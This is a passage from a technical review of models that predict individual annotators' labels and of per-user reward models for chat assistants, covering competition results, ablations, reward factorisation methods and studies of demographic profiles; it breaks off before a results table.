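| MultiPICo: irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 506 | 120 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Par: whether two questions are paraphrases, −5 to 5 | 4 | 400 | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
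| VariErr NLI: whether one text implies another | 4 | 361 | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

Opt-ICL's sarcasm predictions were off by about 0.8 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.2 for a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. On irony, it was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the baseline, which no other team beat significantly. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that the large number of annotators made irony hard, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm data had more annotators and fewer labels from each. A yes-or-no irony label probably also reveals less about a person than a sarcasm rating from 1 to 6.

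The sarcasm baseline was also easier to beat. The most frequent label is the best constant guess when answers are scored only as right or wrong, but the median is best when the score depends on how far off a guess is. On the paraphrase data, which use a scale, a most-frequent-label baseline scored barely better than random guessing. The organisers say the baseline used the most frequent label in the training data, while Nguyen and Dang say it used each annotator's own most frequent label. If the organisers are right, a system could beat it partly by learning how often each person says "ironic", without learning anything about that person's sense of irony.

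Opt-ICL improved more on the baseline when predicting how opinion on a reply would divide (Task A) than when predicting each reader's label (Task B). Its error on irony in Task A was 0.422, against 0.518 for the baseline, a reduction of 19%, compared with 9% in Task B. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but it seems easier to predict that a reply will split its readers than which side each reader will take. The choice of measure can also change which system looks best. *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) compares five annotator models on the same four datasets and finds that none was consistently best, even under a single measure.

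### From a list of labels to an answer

An Opt-ICL prompt begins with a description of the task and a line of facts about the annotator, such as age and gender. It then lists texts that this person has labelled, each followed by its label between two markers, and ends with the new text. Sorensen and Choi limited prompts to 3,000 tokens, enough for an average of 29 examples for sarcasm but only 16 for irony. The prompt therefore included nearly all of a typical sarcasm annotator's training labels, but only about an eighth of a typical irony annotator's, chosen at random.

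The underlying model is the pretrained, 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. After spectrum tuning, Sorensen and Choi trained it again on each competition dataset, using the same format and counting errors only on the answers. Each sequence contained one annotator's labels, so the model could learn both how people usually judge irony in this dataset and what an annotator's earlier answers imply about the next one.

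To make a prediction, the system reads off the model's probability for each permitted label and rescales these to add up to one. For yes-or-no questions it gives the more probable answer. For ratings it gives the median, the point at which the probabilities, added up from the bottom of the scale, reach one half. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for Dev's sarcasm rating:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
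|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The most probable rating is 1, but answering 1 would miss by 2.0 points on average. The running total of the probabilities passes one half at 3, and answering 3 would miss by 1.6 points on average. If the probabilities are accurate, 3 is the best answer under the competition's measure. It can still be an odd description of Dev, who has only a 10% chance of choosing 3. A filter that hides strongly sarcastic replies would do better to use the probabilities themselves.

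Predicting the 18,693 irony labels in the test set took 23.5 hours on one graphics processor, about 4.5 seconds per label. Sorensen and Choi had not tried to make this efficient, and a system could save time by processing a person's examples once and reusing the result. The computation required is still a drawback. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) left direct prediction by language models out of a comparison on 46 datasets because it required too much computation and had done no better than other methods in preliminary tests.

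### How much the past labels contribute

Sorensen and Choi also removed parts of their system one at a time, a procedure called ablation. These are the errors in Task B:

| Version | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| No demographics | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| One past label instead of many | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
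| No training on the target dataset | 0.191 | 0.316 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| No spectrum tuning | 0.157 | 0.303 | 0.120 | 0.247 |
| Neither kind of training | 0.192 | 0.336 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| Neither, with 27 billion parameters | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.120 | 0.246 |

Cutting the examples to one made predictions significantly worse on all four datasets. Removing the demographics made a small difference on irony and no significant difference elsewhere.

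The version given a single past label helps separate personalisation from general competence, because it has information about how people in the dataset usually answer but hardly any about the person in question. On sarcasm, the full system beats the baseline by 0.083 and the single-label version beats it by 0.054, so only about a third of the full system's gain comes from the rest of the person's labels. On irony, the full system's gain is much smaller, at 0.027, but the rest of the labels account for 0.016 of it, more than half.

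With only examples in the prompt, and neither spectrum tuning nor training on the target dataset, the 12-billion-parameter model did worse on irony than always giving the most frequent label. Training on the target dataset helped on sarcasm and irony but made no significant difference on the small datasets, which had about 400 training texts each. Spectrum tuning helped significantly only on irony, and Sorensen and Choi don't know why, since its training data included no irony detection. Each small dataset had only 50 test texts, so differences like the one between 0.243 and 0.270 may well be due to chance.

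The paraphrase result is the best evidence that examples in the prompt contribute something that the model's stored knowledge does not. The prompts for that test included the annotator's ID, which Sorensen and Choi had left out of their other prompts by mistake. The model had trained on hundreds of labels under each of the four IDs, so it could have recalled how each person rates. Yet when they removed all but one of the examples, the error rose from 0.119 to 0.216. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* reports a related difficulty in imitating annotators' explanations as well as their labels on the same two small datasets. A single model trained on all four annotators, with their IDs in the prompt, imitated individuals much less recognisably than separate copies of the model, each trained on one person.

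Longer lists don't always help either. In those experiments, a model with 4 billion parameters predicted inference labels with 46% accuracy from three examples, 57% from forty and 54% from fifty. Training a copy for each annotator raised accuracy to 64%. A model with 235 billion parameters reached 65.5% without such training, from fifty examples and a short written profile of the annotator. A large model can sometimes make up for the lack of training, although Sorensen and Choi found that their trained 12-billion-parameter model beat an untrained one more than twice its size on irony.

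### Which examples to show

If only ten of Dev's labels fit in the prompt, it might matter which ten. Ignatev and colleagues tried two ways of choosing them. The first looks for texts that resemble the new one but not each other. It adds examples one by one, each time taking the text x with the highest value of

0.7 × s(q, x) − 0.3 × max s(x, x′)

Here q is the new text, s measures how similar two texts are, and x′ runs over the examples already chosen. The second way chooses examples in the same proportions as the person's labels. If Dev called 30% of his comments toxic, about three of the ten examples are comments he called toxic.

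With GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind their entry, the two methods' errors differed by at most 0.01 on every dataset. The choice of model mattered far more. On irony, with examples chosen by similarity, the error was 0.294 for GPT-4o but 0.375 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and 0.392 for Meta's Llama 3.1, both worse than the baseline. Ignatev and colleagues attribute the two models' poor results to weak support for some of the nine languages.

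The models were good at copying how people use a scale. One paraphrase annotator gave a 0 to most pairs of questions that did not contradict each other, even unrelated pairs, which the other annotators rated negatively. The models copied this habit when predicting that annotator's ratings, and never predicted 0 for the two annotators who rarely gave it.

The models did worse when annotators disagreed about a text that looked straightforward, and often predicted that everyone would give the same answer. In an example from Ignatev and colleagues, a post recalls when a few small coins were enough to live on, and somebody replies "How old are you?" More than half the annotators found the reply ironic, although its wording doesn't make that obvious. This is consistent with the concern that a person's labels do little to change how chat models interpret a text, but ten other labels may also provide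 too little information to predict how that person would label a new text.

### Explanations that come with the label

For the two small datasets, annotators wrote a short reason for each label. Opt-ICL and DeMeVa included these reasons with the past labels in the prompt, where they can show what a person pays attention to. The benefit seems modest. When examples were chosen by label proportions, adding the reasons lowered GPT-4o's error from 0.14 to 0.13 on paraphrases and from 0.25 to 0.23 on inference, but raised Llama's inference error from 0.22 to 0.25.

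Nguyen and Dang used explanations differently. Their system uses a small BERT-style encoder to turn the text, including the annotator's explanation, into a vector. It turns facts about the annotator into a second vector and passes both to a classifier. But the explanation is for the same item whose label the system has to predict. In the paraphrase data, for example, one annotator rated a pair of questions −1 and explained, "The companies are different," from which a reader can guess that the rating is not high.

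The system's description doesn't make clear whether test items were treated the same way. If they were, the errors of 0.080 and 0.124 measure how well a model can recover a label from its justification. A filter could not then use this method, because it would have no explanation for an item the user hadn't yet judged. On sarcasm and irony, where there were no explanations, the system's results were close to the baseline. Its two wins are therefore weak evidence that small classifiers predict individuals' labels better than prompted language models do.

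### People the model had already met

Opt-ICL could in principle serve Farah, who has labelled nothing so far, as soon as she marks a few comments, without any change to the model. The competition did not test this, because every annotator in the test set had also supplied training labels. The closest evidence comes from the version with neither kind of training, which received these annotators' labels only in the prompt. It beat the baseline comfortably on sarcasm but not on irony. Farah's model would probably do somewhat better, because it could still learn from other people's labels how irony is usually judged.

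Her results would also depend on how much she disagrees with other readers. Lowmanstone and colleagues found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with others, across 46 datasets and 15 algorithms. The algorithms included separate heads but not prompted language models. They did not predict annotators who had labelled more texts significantly better than the rest of their dataset. If the same holds for prompted models, personalisation will be least accurate for the readers who disagree most with the majority label.

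## Reward models fitted to each user's choices

The reward model behind a chat assistant has to turn people's choices between two replies into scores. The standard way to do this is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score, or reward, of reply y to question x, the probability that somebody prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

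If two replies have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being chosen. That probability rises to 0.73 for a reply whose reward is higher by 1, and to 0.90 for one whose reward is higher by 2.2. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the sum of log(1 + e^(−d)) over those choices, where d is the chosen reply's reward minus the rejected reply's.

### One reward for two opposite tastes

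Suppose Ana and Dev each choose ten times between the two styles of answer about a job offer, a clear recommendation and a list of considerations. Ana picks the list nine times, and Dev picks the recommendation nine times. Lists are therefore chosen 10 times out of 20, so a shared reward does best by scoring the two styles equally. It then predicts every choice with a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69, the same as guessing. Separate rewards that score the list 2.2 higher for Ana and the recommendation 2.2 higher for Dev would reduce the average loss to 0.33.

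*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with one user who likes formal replies and another who likes casual ones. The shared reward gives the assistant no reason to choose either style, and if it alternates, both users get the wrong one half the time. If Ben, who shares Ana's taste, joins Ana and Dev and also makes ten choices, lists win 19 of the 30 choices and lead by 0.55 in the shared reward. The shared reward then follows the majority's taste over Dev's.

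### Shared bases and personal weights

Training a separate reward model for Dev would avoid the conflict, but it would typically take thousands of his choices, as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Recommender systems have the same problem, and many address it by assuming that people's tastes are mixtures of a few common patterns.

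A table of the rewards that 1,000 users would give to 10,000 replies, with a row for each user and a column for each reply, has ten million cells. If each row is a weighted mix of the same five rows, the whole table can be calculated from 55,000 numbers, with 5 × 10,000 for the shared rows and 5 × 1,000 for the weights.

An assistant's replies are nearly always new, so no fixed set of columns exists. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, therefore replace the shared rows with a neural network φ, which calculates K basis rewards for any question and reply. User u's reward is a weighted sum of them:

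r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that this user prefers y₁:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, u) = σ(w_u · (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)))

Suppose φ₁ measures how firmly a reply recommends something and φ₂ measures how many considerations it covers. The recommendation scores (3, 1) and the list (1, 3). If Dev's weights are (0.9, 0.1), the recommendation leads by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, and the model gives him an 83% chance of choosing it. If Ana's are (0.2, 0.8), the list leads by 1.2, so her chance of choosing the recommendation is 23%. Real bases don't have such clear meanings, because they are trained only to predict the choices.

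Training learns φ and every user's weights together. Because the two are multiplied together, different starting points can lead to quite different solutions. Once φ is fixed, finding a new user's weights is an ordinary logistic regression with K unknowns, which is far easier and needs far fewer choices.

### Weights below zero

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. With a single basis, every user's weight must then be 1, so everyone has the same reward. Even if the weights didn't have to add up to one, non-negative weights on one basis could not express opposite tastes. If the recommendation leads the list by 2 on that basis, its lead for a user with weight w is 2w. This is never negative, so the model cannot predict that Ana will prefer the list. If weights can be negative, Dev can have +1 and Ana −1, which gives them predicted chances of 88% and 12% of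 choosing the recommendation.

Adding a second basis, the mirror image −φ₁, removes the restriction, because Ana can put all her weight on it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) proves that signed weights on one basis and non-negative weights on such a pair produce exactly the same set of rewards. Non-negative weights therefore require at most twice as many bases. In the paper's test on simulated users with conflicting tastes, LoRe predicted 51% of choices correctly with one basis and 89% with two. The paper's own signed model reached 89% with one.

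Signed weights have their own drawback, because they leave the bases without a fixed meaning. A model could replace φ₁ and φ₂ with their sum and their difference, change Dev's weights from (1, 0) to (½, ½), and predict the same choices. A developer can therefore learn what Dev likes from his complete reward, but not from his weight on any one basis.

### Five ways to represent a user

LoRe and PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) represent each user directly by weights. The earlier *PAL* (2024) instead gives each user an ideal point, and *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), also earlier, uses an encoder, a network that converts the user's past choices into a vector. Variational reward factorisation (VRF), by Lee and colleagues, combines an encoder with weights.

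| Method | What represents the user | How the method finds it for somebody new |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | An ideal point, mixed from shared prototypes | Adjusts the mixture step by step to fit the person's choices |
| Variational preference learning | A vector, with a measure of its uncertainty | Computes it from the choices in one pass through the encoder |
| LoRe | Non-negative weights that add up to one | Adjusts the weights step by step, with the bases fixed |
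| PReF | Weights of either sign | Fits a logistic regression to 10 to 20 questions that the method selects |
| VRF | A probability distribution, converted into non-negative weights | Computes it in one pass, then compares it with shared distributions |

In one version of PAL, a reply's reward depends on how close it is to the user's ideal point. This suits somebody who likes replies of medium length, since both shorter and longer ones are further from the ideal. A weighted sum can represent this preference only if one of its bases already peaks at medium length. In another version, the ideal point depends on the question. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of the factorised reward. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses PAL for comparison, with the reward defined as the dot product of the ideal point and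 a vector for the reply.

Variational preference learning feeds the user's vector and the reply into one network, so it does not assume that rewards add up from separate parts. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback of this flexibility called posterior collapse, which also occurred in the paper's own experiments. The encoder that produces the user's vector stops capturing useful information about the user, so the reward is in effect shared by all users. The paper adds that the encoder needs a fixed number of choices from each new user.

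VRF treats each choice as an uncertain measurement of the user's position in a space of tastes. It averages the measurements, giving more weight to the more certain ones. If one choice suggests a position of 1 with a variance of 1, and another suggests 3 with a variance of 4, the combined position is (1/1 + 3/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 1.4 and the combined variance is 0.8. The method then compares this distribution with K shared ones, each of which belongs to a basis reward, and puts more weight on those nearby. (Each additional choice lowers the combined variance, even if the choices conflict, so the model can only register inconsistency by giving single choices a large variance.)

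VRF also makes weaker predictions when a user's bases disagree. If μ is the weighted average of the leads that the bases give a reply and s² is their variance, the lead that enters the Bradley-Terry formula is

μ / √(1 + πs²/8)

Suppose Carla has equal weight on two bases. The recommendation leads by 2 on one, and the list leads by 1 on the other. Then μ = 0.5 and s² = 2.25, and the recommendation's lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.36.

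The encoders are also much faster. In tests by Lee and colleagues, computing a new user's representation took less than a millisecond with an encoder and 83 to 114 milliseconds with the methods that fit weights step by step. Either is fast enough for a single user, but the slowest method would take more than 30 hours for a million users.

### From a per-user reward to a reply

A reward model only scores replies, so a developer still has to connect it to the assistant. The simplest way is best-of-N sampling, in which the assistant writes N replies and Dev sees the one that his reward model scores highest. This requires no further training, but it can only choose among the replies the assistant has written, so Dev still gets a list if all N of them are lists.

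The reward can also change how probable each reply is in the first place. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, uses the standard formula

π_u(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(η r_u(x, y))

where π₀ is the original assistant and η sets how strongly the reward affects it. Suppose the assistant writes a list 80% of the time and a recommendation 20% of the time. For Dev, whose reward puts the recommendation ahead by 1.6, η = 1 raises the share of recommendations to 55% and η = 2 raises it to 86%. For Ana, whose reward puts the list ahead by 1.2, η = 1 lowers it to 7%.

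A developer can't train a separate assistant for every possible set of weights. Bose and colleagues cite methods that train one language model for each basis reward and combine the K models according to a user's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues steer a single model as it generates text, without changing its parameters. A developer can also skip the reward at this stage and train the assistant to take the user's vector as input along with the question.

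When Shenfeld and colleagues applied PReF to GPT-4o with real users, people preferred the personalised replies to the default ones 67% of the time. That is a clear improvement on the default, but the figure doesn't isolate the effect of personal weights. Replies tuned to a shared reward might also have beaten the defaults. The separate effect of each user's weights is easier to measure on recorded choices, where the same reward model can make predictions with and without them. (A high score there has its own risks, since a user who tends to choose replies that agree with him will get a reward that favours agreement.)

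### Small gains on real choices

Most tests on real people use PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects with 1,500 people from 75 countries. Lee and colleagues note that its users have only 5.7 conversations each on average. For every method, they retrained a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and tested only on new users. Its own method assigns a user's choices to a limited set of shared "persona" codes and combines these with the current conversation to separate stable traits from the situation. The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly on PRISM, where guessing would score 50%.

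| Method | Lee and colleagues: seen users | Lee and colleagues: new users | Zhang and colleagues: new users, 3B model | Zhang and colleagues: new users, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 60.0 | 60.2 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| Variational preference learning | 59.6 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 60.8 | 60.8 | – | – |
| LoRe | 60.4 | 59.7 | 53.6 | 51.7 |
| VRF | 62.1 | 61.6 | – | – |
| EpiPersona | – | – | 60.2 | 58.5 |

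In both studies, the best personalised method is the researchers' own, and it beats the shared reward by 1.4 to 3.7 points. The older methods sometimes do worse than the shared reward. Variational preference learning does worse than it in one study and better in the other, so the ranking evidently depends on the underlying model and how the researchers divided the data.

Gains are larger with simulated users, but not for every method. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark with simulated users, Lee and colleagues' shared reward predicted 90.4% of choices in the setting with the most diverse tastes, and VRF predicted 95.3%. LoRe, PAL, PReF and variational preference learning all scored below the shared reward on average across seen and new users. PReF scored 94.4% on seen users but 81.1% on new ones.

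*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which each user's requirements are meant to decide which reply is better. For each of 2,830 questions, each from a different user, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply to satisfy that user's requirements and another to avoid them. Human reviewers scored the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the requirements, and the second kind 1.4 to 1.5. Both kinds scored above 4 for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

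The most accurate reward model, again Gemini 3 Flash, had no information about the user but chose correctly in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. A reward model can therefore do fairly well on personal preferences without personalisation. What one person wants evidently overlaps a good deal with what people want in general. The two kinds of reply also differed somewhat in quality, with reviewers rating the first about 4.9 for helpfulness and the second about 4.4.

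The personalised methods did worse. PAL scored about 50% and variational preference learning scored between 58% and 67%. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so methods designed to learn from a series of choices had little data to learn from.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether a better benchmark score leads to better replies. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the replies each helped produce. The rank correlation was 0.26 with best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 with reinforcement learning, higher than for two older benchmarks. With only six models, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance, so accuracy on recorded choices is at best a rough guide to how well an assistant will serve its user.

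### Splitting the shared part from the personal part

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to measure what the personal weights contribute. It divides each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The shared part and each user's part, δ_u, can be positive or negative. Training fits them together, with a separate penalty on large values of each. Setting every δ_u to zero after training leaves only the shared reward, and the resulting drop in accuracy shows how much personalisation contributes.

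They applied the method to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a study with 15,000 participants in five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 English-speaking users who had each made at least 50 usable choices, with a median of 225 per user. They held out whole conversation turns for testing, so that choices from the same turn never appeared in both training and test data. For PRISM they used the published split, which has 1,029 users and a median of 15 test choices per user. An existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, all kept fixed, turned each reply into a vector of 4,096 numbers.

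On Community Alignment, the existing reward model predicted 64.0% of the choices correctly, and Reward Basis Decomposition improved on it by 3.0 points. Removing all the personal deviations changed the result by 0.07 points, well within the variation between runs, so the entire improvement came from adapting the shared reward to the new data. A comparison with the original reward model alone would have made the improvement look like an effect of personalisation.

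On both datasets, a user's own reward also predicted their choices no better than the reward of another user chosen at random. The result held when Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty on personal deviations. It also held for the 141 Community Alignment users with at least 200 choices and for the 37 with at least 250.

New users didn't benefit either. The researchers trained the shared part on 140 users, then fitted only the deviations for the other 60. The shared reward alone predicted 66.6% of the new users' choices. After fitting each person's deviation to 5, 10, 25 or 50 of their choices, accuracy was 65.4%, 65.5%, 66.3% and 66.1%, respectively. None of these amounts of personal data produced a gain, though the losses are about as large as the variation between runs and may be due to chance.

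To check that the method could find personal tastes, the researchers created 60 simulated users who each liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. All of them judged replies from the same pool. If each user had instead received replies written specially for them, a shared reward could have succeeded just by recognising those replies. Users disagreed on 37% of the pairs. In one run, a shared reward predicted 52% of choices, while each user's own reward predicted 91%.

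In a second check, Eldagla and colleagues added artificial preferences to the real PRISM data. They picked one direction in the space of reply vectors, removed users' existing preferences along it, and made half the users favour it and half oppose it. With 15 choices per user, accuracy was 54% without the added preferences and 83% with them.

In the same study, Eldagla and colleagues explain why earlier results for LoRe looked much better. The software released with LoRe stored each chosen reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a list, so the rejected replies reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could pick the right reply from the punctuation alone. After they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as for the unmodified reward model. LoRe's developers told them privately that the bug had affected the published figures. Those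 figures are therefore no longer evidence for factorising rewards, though the bug does not undermine the general idea.

### How much the null result rules out

On Community Alignment, the contribution of the deviations varied by only about 0.2 points around zero across runs, which suggests that any personal effect this model can represent is small. The users may still have had different tastes, because real preferences would be much harder to find than the planted ones.

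The weaker of the two added signals on PRISM was half as long as the typical difference between two reply vectors. If such differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the component along any one direction would typically be about 1/64 of their length, so the added signal would be about thirty times larger than an ordinary component. The simulated users also answered without error, and the researchers left out pairs that a user would have found nearly equal. The method could have missed a moderate preference in someone who sometimes chooses carelessly.

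Both checks also used artificial tastes, defined as directions in the space of reply vectors. The checks therefore show that the method can recover a taste the vectors represent, but not whether the vectors represent what real people disagree about. The vectors came from a reward model originally trained to give each reply one score for everybody, so the model may have kept little information about qualities that some people like and others dislike.

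Lee and colleagues retrained their entire model, which could let it recover such information. This might explain why they found a gain of about two points on PRISM where Eldagla and colleagues found none. But some or all of that gain could come from better training rather than personalisation. When Lee and colleagues replaced their cautious loss with the ordinary one, VRF's accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below the shared reward's 60.1%. Giving VRF another user's past choices at test time would help show how much of the gain is personal, since only that part should disappear.

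The amount of data per person is not the whole explanation either, because the classifiers described earlier gained from a few dozen labels per annotator, and the Community Alignment users had made far more choices than that. But part of the classifiers' gain came from learning how each person used the rating scale. If Ana rates everything highly, her habit adds the same amount to the reward of both replies and cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. A per-user reward model can learn only from real differences in taste, which may be smaller and depend more on the question.

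### When differences between users help

Kang opens with this mixed evidence, including a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues in which shared rewards often did as well as or better than personalised ones. Kang then asks under what conditions personalised learning should work. The measure of success is regret, the total reward a user loses over all rounds when the assistant gives a reply other than the best one for that person.

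By the main theorem, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long learning continues, provided the users are diverse enough. If they are not, regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for every learning method in a broad class. The logarithm grows slowly, doubling between a thousand rounds and a million, but it has no upper limit.

Diverse enough means that the users' weights must cover every direction of the basis rewards that could change which reply is best. A simple sufficient condition is that the matrix

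G = E[w_u w_uᵀ]

the average over users of each weight vector multiplied by its own transpose, has full rank. Suppose there are two bases, and every user's weights are a multiple of (1, 1). If the model overestimates the first basis by some amount and underestimates the second by the same amount, the errors cancel for everyone. No number of choices from these users can reveal the mistake. Once there are also users with weights (1, 0), the errors show up in their choices.

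This gives a developer a reason to recruit people with unusual tastes even when the aim is to serve people with typical tastes. Recruiting them probably matters more for users who join later. Kang's theorem covers a fixed set of users, but the example suggests that if Farah's weights were (1, 0) and nobody like her had contributed to training, the bases could have a fault that even fitting her weights perfectly could not correct.

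When the model learns from recorded choices rather than continuing interaction, diversity among users makes expected regret fall exponentially as data accumulates, so each tenfold reduction takes roughly the same number of additional choices. Kang assumes that real rewards have exactly the factorised form and that each user's best reply beats the next best by some minimum margin. The supporting evidence comes from simulations. One ran for 400,000 rounds with ten users, or about 40,000 choices per user, compared with a median of 225 in the Community Alignment sample. The theorem shows that large amounts of data from diverse users can make expected regret very small, but not that any particular dataset has enough data or diversity to do so.

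### Choices without names attached

All the methods so far require a record of which choices came from the same person, which many collections of feedback lack. Kalra and colleagues recover the main lines of disagreement from anonymous choices. For each choice, they subtract the vector of the rejected option from the vector of the chosen one. Ana's differences point towards lists and Dev's point away from them, so the average is close to zero and a shared reward captures neither preference. But the differences vary widely along that direction, so principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data varies most, can detect it without a record of who made which choice.

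The analysis treats a direction v and its opposite −v as the same, so Kalra and colleagues keep both as possible tastes. After a new user makes a few choices, the method weights each direction by how well it predicts them. If v always scores the option Dev chose 1 point higher than the other, v gets a weight of 0.73 and −v gets 0.27. The formula averages over the choices, so three consistent choices give the same weights as three hundred. More choices make the estimate more reliable, but they don't make the predictions more confident.

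Variation also doesn't always mean that users disagree. If nobody cares whether a reply has headings, people will choose replies with and without them at random, and the differences will vary along that direction too. The method therefore has to learn which directions matter from the new user's own choices. Kalra and colleagues tested it only on simulated control tasks, such as driving and moving a robot arm, where it predicted preferences better than variational preference learning did. They built on work by Luo and colleagues, who applied the same kind of analysis to language models' reward vectors in 2025.

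*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of experts to learn from anonymous choices about text. The experts are small reward models that each score a reply, and a router weights their scores according to the question. Because the usual training produced experts that behaved almost alike, the paper adds penalties that make the router rely on few experts at a time, use all of them about equally overall, and keep the experts' scores different. On a set of Reddit questions, the experts then specialised by subject, such as cooking or fiction.

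To personalise the model, they retrained only the router on choices that reflected a particular set of preferences. With 50 examples, accuracy on the personalisation benchmark RPR rose by 25.8 points, compared with 9.6 points for the same design without the penalties. A model trained on anonymous choices can therefore still be personalised later, provided that its experts differ from one another. However, the specialised version was two to three points less accurate than the ordinary mixture on the Reddit questions, partly because the router did not always give the most weight to the best expert.

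## Serving a new user from few labels or a profile

When Farah installs the comment filter, she has labelled nothing and has no head, token or embedding of her own. A new embedding would keep its arbitrary starting values until she labelled something, so at first she gets the same prediction as everybody else, P(y | x).

To do better, the filter needs some information about her. She could fill in a profile, label a few comments, share things she has written, or describe what she wants to hide.

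### A profile in place of an ID

A profile usually lists sociodemographic attributes such as age, gender, race and education. If s is Farah's profile, the model estimates P(y | x, s), the average of P(y | x, a) over all people a who share that profile. This improves on P(y | x) only if those people judge texts similarly to each other and differently from everyone else.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether a language model can learn such patterns. They combined five datasets from the United States, with 2,614 annotators and about 147,000 labels:

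| Judgement | Texts | Annotators | Labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets, 1 to 5 | 1,993 | 261 | 48 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments, 1 to 5 | 1,500 | 262 | 50 |
| Politeness of emails, 1 to 5 | 3,718 | 506 | 49 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations: yes, unsure or no | 350 | 104 | 350 |
| Sentiment of tweets, 1 to 5 | 14,071 | 1,481 | 41 |

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model, to predict each annotator's label. One version received only the text. The others also received a line with four attributes of the annotator (race, age, gender and education), an ID number, or both. They trained every version 30 times on each task to distinguish small differences from chance.

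They also split the data in two ways. The instance split holds out some texts for testing, but the same annotators appear in training and testing. This resembles Dev's situation, since the model has his labels and must judge a new comment. The annotator split holds out some people, as in Farah's case. For sentiment, the model trained on labels from 1,036 people and predicted the labels of 297 others. The training annotators could have already labelled the test texts, which makes this test easier than real use.

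On the instance split, attributes improved predictions on all five tasks, but IDs improved them much more, and using both was not substantially better than using IDs alone. On the annotator split, neither made more than a negligible difference. This is expected for IDs, since a new annotator's ID carries no information, but it is more surprising for attributes, which had seemed to help on the instance split.

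Attributes were unreliable without fine-tuning, even for the first kind of test. Orlikowski and colleagues gave them to the chat version of Llama 3 8B and found that they mostly had no effect or a slightly negative one, apart from a gain of about three points on politeness. A 70-billion-parameter version did better with attributes on three tasks and worse on two.

### Profiles that worked as names

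The two splits give different results because a detailed profile can identify a person. Only one annotator in the intimacy data was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with no more than a high school education. A model trained on his labels can use that description as an ID number. By contrast, sixteen annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree. Their shared description lets the model learn only what they have in common.

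Orlikowski and colleagues therefore compared annotators who had unique profiles with those who had one of the most common profiles. Attributes clearly improved predictions for people with unique profiles, but brought no consistent or substantial gain for the others. If the model had been learning how groups judge texts, predictions for people with common profiles should have improved too, since the training data contained more people with each of those profiles. The researchers conclude that the model mostly used the attributes to identify individual annotators.

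They also mention another possible explanation, that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their judgements more strongly. The comparison alone can't rule this out. Even if it is true, it would do little to help a new user with a rare profile, because the model would have few or no other people with that profile to learn from.

The result covers only four attributes, none of them about the task itself. Still, it is consistent with the 2025 competition, where removing demographics from the winning system's prompts made little difference.

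### A study where profiles did better than IDs

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They used the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected, and described each rater in ordinary sentences placed before the comment. Some sentences gave demographics and others gave survey answers, such as which kinds of sites the rater used, whether toxic comments had ever targeted them, and whether they considered such comments a problem. The model was RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. The table shows the average difference between its predictions and individual ratings, which were on a scale from 0 to 4.

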